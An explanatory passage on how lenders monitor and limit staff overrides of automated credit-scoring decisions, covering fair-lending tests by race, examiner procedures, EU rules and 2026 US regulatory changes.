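A loan officer who wants to override a decline often needs approval from someone with less to gain from the loan. Tobias Berg tested this kind of check in *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), using nearly 75,000 mortgage applications from a large European bank. If an application looked risky on its recorded facts, both the loan officer and a risk manager had to approve it. The bank used a sharp threshold to decide which applications needed the second approval, and moved it during the period studied.

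Applicants just above and just below the threshold for involving a risk manager are almost alike, so a sudden difference in their repayment probably comes from the risk manager's involvement. Berg found that this involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

That is a large effect, but it comes from one bank, and the default rate doesn't show how many sound applicants the risk managers turned away. It also seems at odds with what happened when the FHA ended its compulsory reviews, because defaults among similar borrowers did not rise. One possible reason is that Berg's risk managers were checking colleagues whose job was to bring in loans. The FHA's rule made the lender's own underwriter assess the file, without adding an independent reviewer.

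Brown and co-authors found that loan officers propose inflated ratings when they know a credit officer will review them, which weakens the second signature as a check. Their evidence covers 10,568 ratings of 3,661 small firms at six retail banks. The more experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers were least likely to correct, so they seem to have learned from experience where the checks were weak.

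This can also spoil the check for honest staff. If a credit officer expects everybody to add a grade and routinely takes one off, staff who add nothing will see their clients rated a grade too low and will soon learn to add one. A lender can at least detect this if it keeps both the proposed and final ratings and compares them with repayment.

### One month's override report

In the opening example, the engine declined 300 of 1,000 applicants and staff approved 30 of the 300. Take those as one month's figures, and suppose that 240 of the 300 were White and 60 were Black. A report of the low-side overrides might look like this:

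| Recorded reason for approving | White (240 declined by the engine) | Black (60 declined by the engine) |
|---|---|---|
| Large deposits at the lender | 12 | 0 |
| Documented explanation for late payments | 9 | 2 |
| Management's rule for returning customers | 4 | 1 |
| Other, or left blank | 2 | 0 |
| All low-side overrides | 27 (11.3%) | 3 (5.0%) |

Staff reversed the engine more than twice as often for White applicants. To see whether chance could explain that, the lender compares the gap with how much such gaps normally vary when both groups have the same underlying rate, here the pooled 10%:

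z = (0.1125 − 0.05) ÷ √[0.1 × 0.9 × (1/240 + 1/60)] = 0.0625 ÷ 0.0433 = 1.4

Statisticians usually want a z of at least 1.96 before they call a gap significant. If staff treated the two groups alike, a gap at least this wide in either direction would turn up about 15% of the time.

So the gap could be chance, but that doesn't show that nothing is wrong. If staff really did approve 11.3% of one group and 5% of the other every month, a test on a single month would detect the difference only about one time in four. A second month with identical figures would raise z to 2.0. But testing every month and reacting to any month that fails leads to false alarms. Over a year of monthly tests at the usual 5% significance level, a lender that treats everyone alike has a 46% chance of at least one. It's better to fix the period in advance, for example the latest 12 months.

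High-side overrides belong in the same report. Suppose the engine approved 600 White and 100 Black applicants, and staff refused 27 of the White applicants (4.5%) and 8 of the Black applicants (8%). That gives a z of about 1.5, which also falls short of statistical significance. But because the low-side and high-side gaps come from different applicants and both disadvantage Black applicants, the lender can combine them. The standard way is to add the two z values and divide by √2, which gives 2.1, a significant result. The lender would miss this disparity if it tested each type of override separately or looked only at the overall override rate.

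Mortgage lenders can compare override rates by race because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to report each applicant's race. For most other loans, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask. Card issuers therefore have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which makes any real gap in override rates harder to measure.

### What an examiner would do next

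An examiner would compare White applicants approved by override with refused Black applicants who had similar scores, as the OCC advised, then do the reverse for high-side overrides. Under the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which the federal bank regulators share, examiners look at refused minority applicants who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring White applicant approved by override. They then ask whether the reason for approving any of those White applicants also applied to the refused applicants.

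Suppose the lowest score among the 27 White overrides is 182, and 34 of the 57 refused Black applicants scored 182 or more. The examiner reads those 34 files. The deposits row in the table is a clue to what to look for, because without it the rates differ only slightly, at 6.3% and 5%.

If five of the 34 Black applicants had deposits as large as those of the approved White applicants, the lender has to explain why staff did not count those deposits. Without a good explanation, this looks like disparate treatment. If none of the 34 had large deposits, staff applied a neutral criterion that favours White applicants, which is a question of disparate impact. The examiner should also ask who raised the subject of deposits. If staff asked White applicants about deposits but left Black applicants to mention them on their own, the files might not show the unequal treatment.

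When a lender's staff follow no consistent standard, comparing pairs of files proves little, and the examiner may need a regression instead. The OCC argued this in the appeal that matches the Deposit Guaranty case.

### Following the loans

The OCC also told banks to measure repayment for each category of override and to phase out any category they couldn't show to be effective. This is hard for a small lender to do. Thirty overrides a month make 360 a year. If the engine correctly predicts that 10% of these borrowers will default, the lender should expect 36 defaults, but anything from about 25 to 47 could plausibly be chance. A default rate of 6% (22 defaults) would therefore stand out. If staff chose borrowers well enough to cut the rate to 8% (29 defaults), they would save the lender money, but the result would still fall within the range expected by chance.

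The lender also has to keep its files long enough to learn from them. Regulation B generally requires it to keep consumer applications for 25 months after it tells the applicant its decision. A borrower's credit quality can take nearly that long to become apparent, so a lender that destroys files as soon as the law allows has very little time to study them.

The comparison still has no benchmark, because nobody knows how the other declined applicants would have repaid. A lender could find out, and learn whether its staff choose better than chance, by lending to a few of them at random. The *Retail Lending* handbook describes well-run banks as limiting tests of a new product channel to, for example, 5% of new loans. Under the same limit, a lender that makes 695 loans a month could make 35 test loans. On the $10,000 personal loans from the earlier example, a 10% default rate means an expected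 loss of $150 each, or about $5,250 a month.

A less expensive practice is to keep a log of events that affect lending. The OCC recommended this and said many banks didn't have one. For example, an analyst who sees high-side overrides jump in late 2025 will want to know that Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score that November.

### Is there an official limit?

Regulators set no official maximum override rate. The OCC told banks to write their own policy on the maximum, and noted that the manual supplied with a purchased scorecard prescribes a reasonable level. It thought the same rate could be excessive or reasonable depending on the product, whether the score made the decision or only informed it, and how recently the bank had moved from human judgement to scoring. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), each bank also sets its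 own score cutoffs to suit its appetite for risk. The meaning of a single limit on overrides would therefore vary from bank to bank.

People in the scoring business often quote 10% as the highest override rate a lender should allow, but this is industry lore, and they usually don't say what the 10% is a percentage of. The lender in the example has a low-side rate of exactly 10% and an overall rate of 6.5%, so it is at the limit by the first measure and comfortably within it by the second.

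In 1997, the OCC was as concerned about consistency as about the number of overrides. Wayne Rushton, the OCC official who signed the bulletin, said that frequent overrides made a bank more likely to apply its criteria unevenly, according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*. But he did not object to a bank overriding more often to expand some kind of lending, provided it did so fairly.

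### How a limit goes wrong

A low override rate can mean that staff and engine are both doing well, that staff accept whatever the engine returns without thinking, or that they change the inputs until it returns the verdict they want, as at the European bank where the recorded rate was zero. A lender can test whether staff are deferring to the engine by adding a few files with planted errors to the queue, such as another person's foreclosure on the credit report, and counting how many the staff catch.

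A high override rate can mean that staff are undisciplined or that the model is failing. The 2011 guidance on model risk from the OCC and the Federal Reserve treated a high rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, as a frequent sign that the model needed rebuilding. If underwriters keep approving applicants with several part-time jobs, and those applicants keep repaying, the sensible response is to revise the model to account for that kind of income. A strict cap on overrides would leave the model unchanged and lose those good borrowers.

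A change in the engine can also push a lender over its cap. Suppose the engine in the example becomes stricter and declines 340 applicants a month, the original 300 plus 40 it used to approve. Staff still approve 30 of the 300, and they approve 25 of the 40, whom they would have accepted before. The low-side rate rises from 10% to 16% (55 out of 340), though no employee has become more lenient. To get back to 10%, staff would have to refuse 21 people they think are good risks.

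A monthly limit can also make an applicant's outcome depend on the date. If the limit is 30 overrides and staff have used them all by the 24th, an applicant with an excellent explanation is refused on the 25th when she would not have been on the 3rd. Lenders can avoid most of this by treating the limit as a trigger for review. That is closer to what the OCC intended, since it wanted banks to monitor override levels partly to find out whether their models were missing something important.

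### Checks after a mortgage closes

Mortgage lenders face further checks because they sell most of their loans. Fannie Mae requires them to review a sample of loans every month after closing, normally either a random 10% or a statistically valid sample. Reviewers verify the income, employment and other facts again and check that the loan should have been approved. Lenders must also review some loans before closing, when they can still fix mistakes.

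This is a good defence against altered inputs, because the reviewer goes back to the employer or the bank instead of relying on the figure in the system. It is nearly useless for finding wrongful refusals, since a refused application never closes. The FHA partly addresses this by having lenders review a sample of the applications they reject. In the example, where staff refused 305 applicants, a 10% sample would be about 30 files a month, and on average only three or four of them would be high-side overrides. A lender worried about high-side overrides would do better to review all 35. Audit advice on BankersOnline, a site for bank compliance staff, similarly recommends reviewing every score override in both directions.

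### Telling the applicant why

Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

When software and a person both have a part in the decision, the official commentary on the regulation ties the reasons to the stage that the applicant failed:

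- If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.
- If the applicant passed the score and an employee then refused her, the reasons must be the ones the employee considered, even if the score also took them into account.
- If the score fell in a review band and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages.

The reason given for a high-side override must therefore come from the underwriter, not the engine. Suppose an applicant passes the automated check, but the underwriter refuses her because she changed jobs twice last year. The notice has to give the job changes as the reason. If the lender's software fills in the notice automatically from the weakest items in her score, it might list high card balances instead, which would be untrue and would lead her to fix the wrong problem.

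Adverse action notices also help to police overrides, because an auditor can compare the reason the applicant received with the code the employee entered. This check is weak if the employee invented both, and it can't catch approvals given as favours, because only refused applicants get a notice.

### Europe's rules on overriding a rating

European Union law is more specific but covers a narrower subject. Large banks there may use their own models to rate borrowers and calculate how much capital they need, so an override that makes a borrower look safer also reduces the capital required for the loan. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank with such a model to document when people may override its inputs or outputs and who may approve this. The bank must also record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans performed for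 each of those people.

Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on these models, each bank should also set its own maximum acceptable override rate for each model and act when staff exceed it. It should give staff less room to lower a risk estimate than to raise one.

The rules go beyond the American guidance of 1997 in two ways. They cover changes to inputs as well as outputs, which addresses the main way around an override ban, provided the bank can see the changes. They also include analysis of each employee's overrides, which would expose someone whose overrides go badly even when the average looks fine. However, an employee who makes 20 overrides a year will not produce enough defaults for a firm judgement. The rules concern ratings and capital, so a bank that rates an applicant correctly and then refuses the loan for a bad reason has not broken them.

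### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Lenders can also control overrides by making the engine's verdict final on most applications and sending staff only those with uncertain verdicts. If the lender in the example sent staff 100 of its 1,000 applications, they could change at most 100 decisions, and the lender would not need a cap on overrides.

Computer scientists call this idea "learning to defer", and Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Their system refers a case to a person based on whether the person is likely to do better on it, rather than on whether the case is hard. Suppose the engine is wrong on 30% of applicants near the cutoff. If staff are wrong on 25% of the same applicants, the lender should refer those applicants to staff, as long as the review costs less than the mistakes it prevents. If staff are wrong on 35%, the lender should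 leave the decisions to the engine, however uncertain the engine is.

The car lender's underwriters did worst relative to the engine on the loans that were hardest to predict. Before a lender sends uncertain cases to its own staff, it has to measure how well they decide such cases, which requires randomly letting the engine decide some of them.

The approach can also miss errors in the data, which may lead an engine to a firm but wrong verdict. An applicant whose credit report shows a stranger's foreclosure may get a decline well outside the uncertain range, and only a person who asks her about it will find the mistake. So a lender that adopts the approach still needs a way for applicants to dispute the data.

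### The US rules in December 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their guidance on model risk. The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinded the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, whose appendix contained override formulas and advice to set a maximum override rate. The announcement covers testing, monitoring, validation and clear roles in general terms and does not mention overrides.

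The new guidance is also softer, with no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple rules. A scorecard should count as a model. A rule that rejects every applicant with a credit score below 640 probably doesn't, although it may turn away more people than any individual underwriter.

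The OCC's *Retail Lending*, *Credit Card Lending* and *Installment Lending* handbooks still appear to be in place. *Credit Risk* (2026), in which the OCC replaced another lending booklet in June, does not list them among the documents withdrawn, and no title in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, announces their withdrawal. *Retail Lending* still refers examiners to the 2011 guidance, now rescinded, for advice on scoring models.

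The April guidance excludes generative AI. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help examiners assess how banks use it, including in credit decisions. (The document uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI.) Examiners may base a system's risk on the potential consequences of its actions and the degree of human oversight, and need not consider its technical sophistication. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A conventional scorecard therefore stays under the April guidance, while a language model that reads the files of refused applicants and suggests overrides would come under the November framework.

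Fair-lending supervision has narrowed. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact and removed it from their handbook (OCC, *Fair Lending*, 2025). The CFPB's change to Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, dropped disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the duty to give reasons for a refusal, and disparate treatment is still illegal. Comparing overrides by race is therefore as relevant to federal examiners as before, but overlays and neutral criteria, such as the deposits in the example, now concern them much less.

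The courts could reverse part of this. Two civil-rights and community groups, a consulting firm and a company that tests algorithms for bias sued over the Regulation B changes in Washington on 27 May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. A second suit followed in Massachusetts in October.

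Mortgage lenders have less room to relax, because private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some states have their own rules. New Jersey adopted a rule that covers mortgages, and in September the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).
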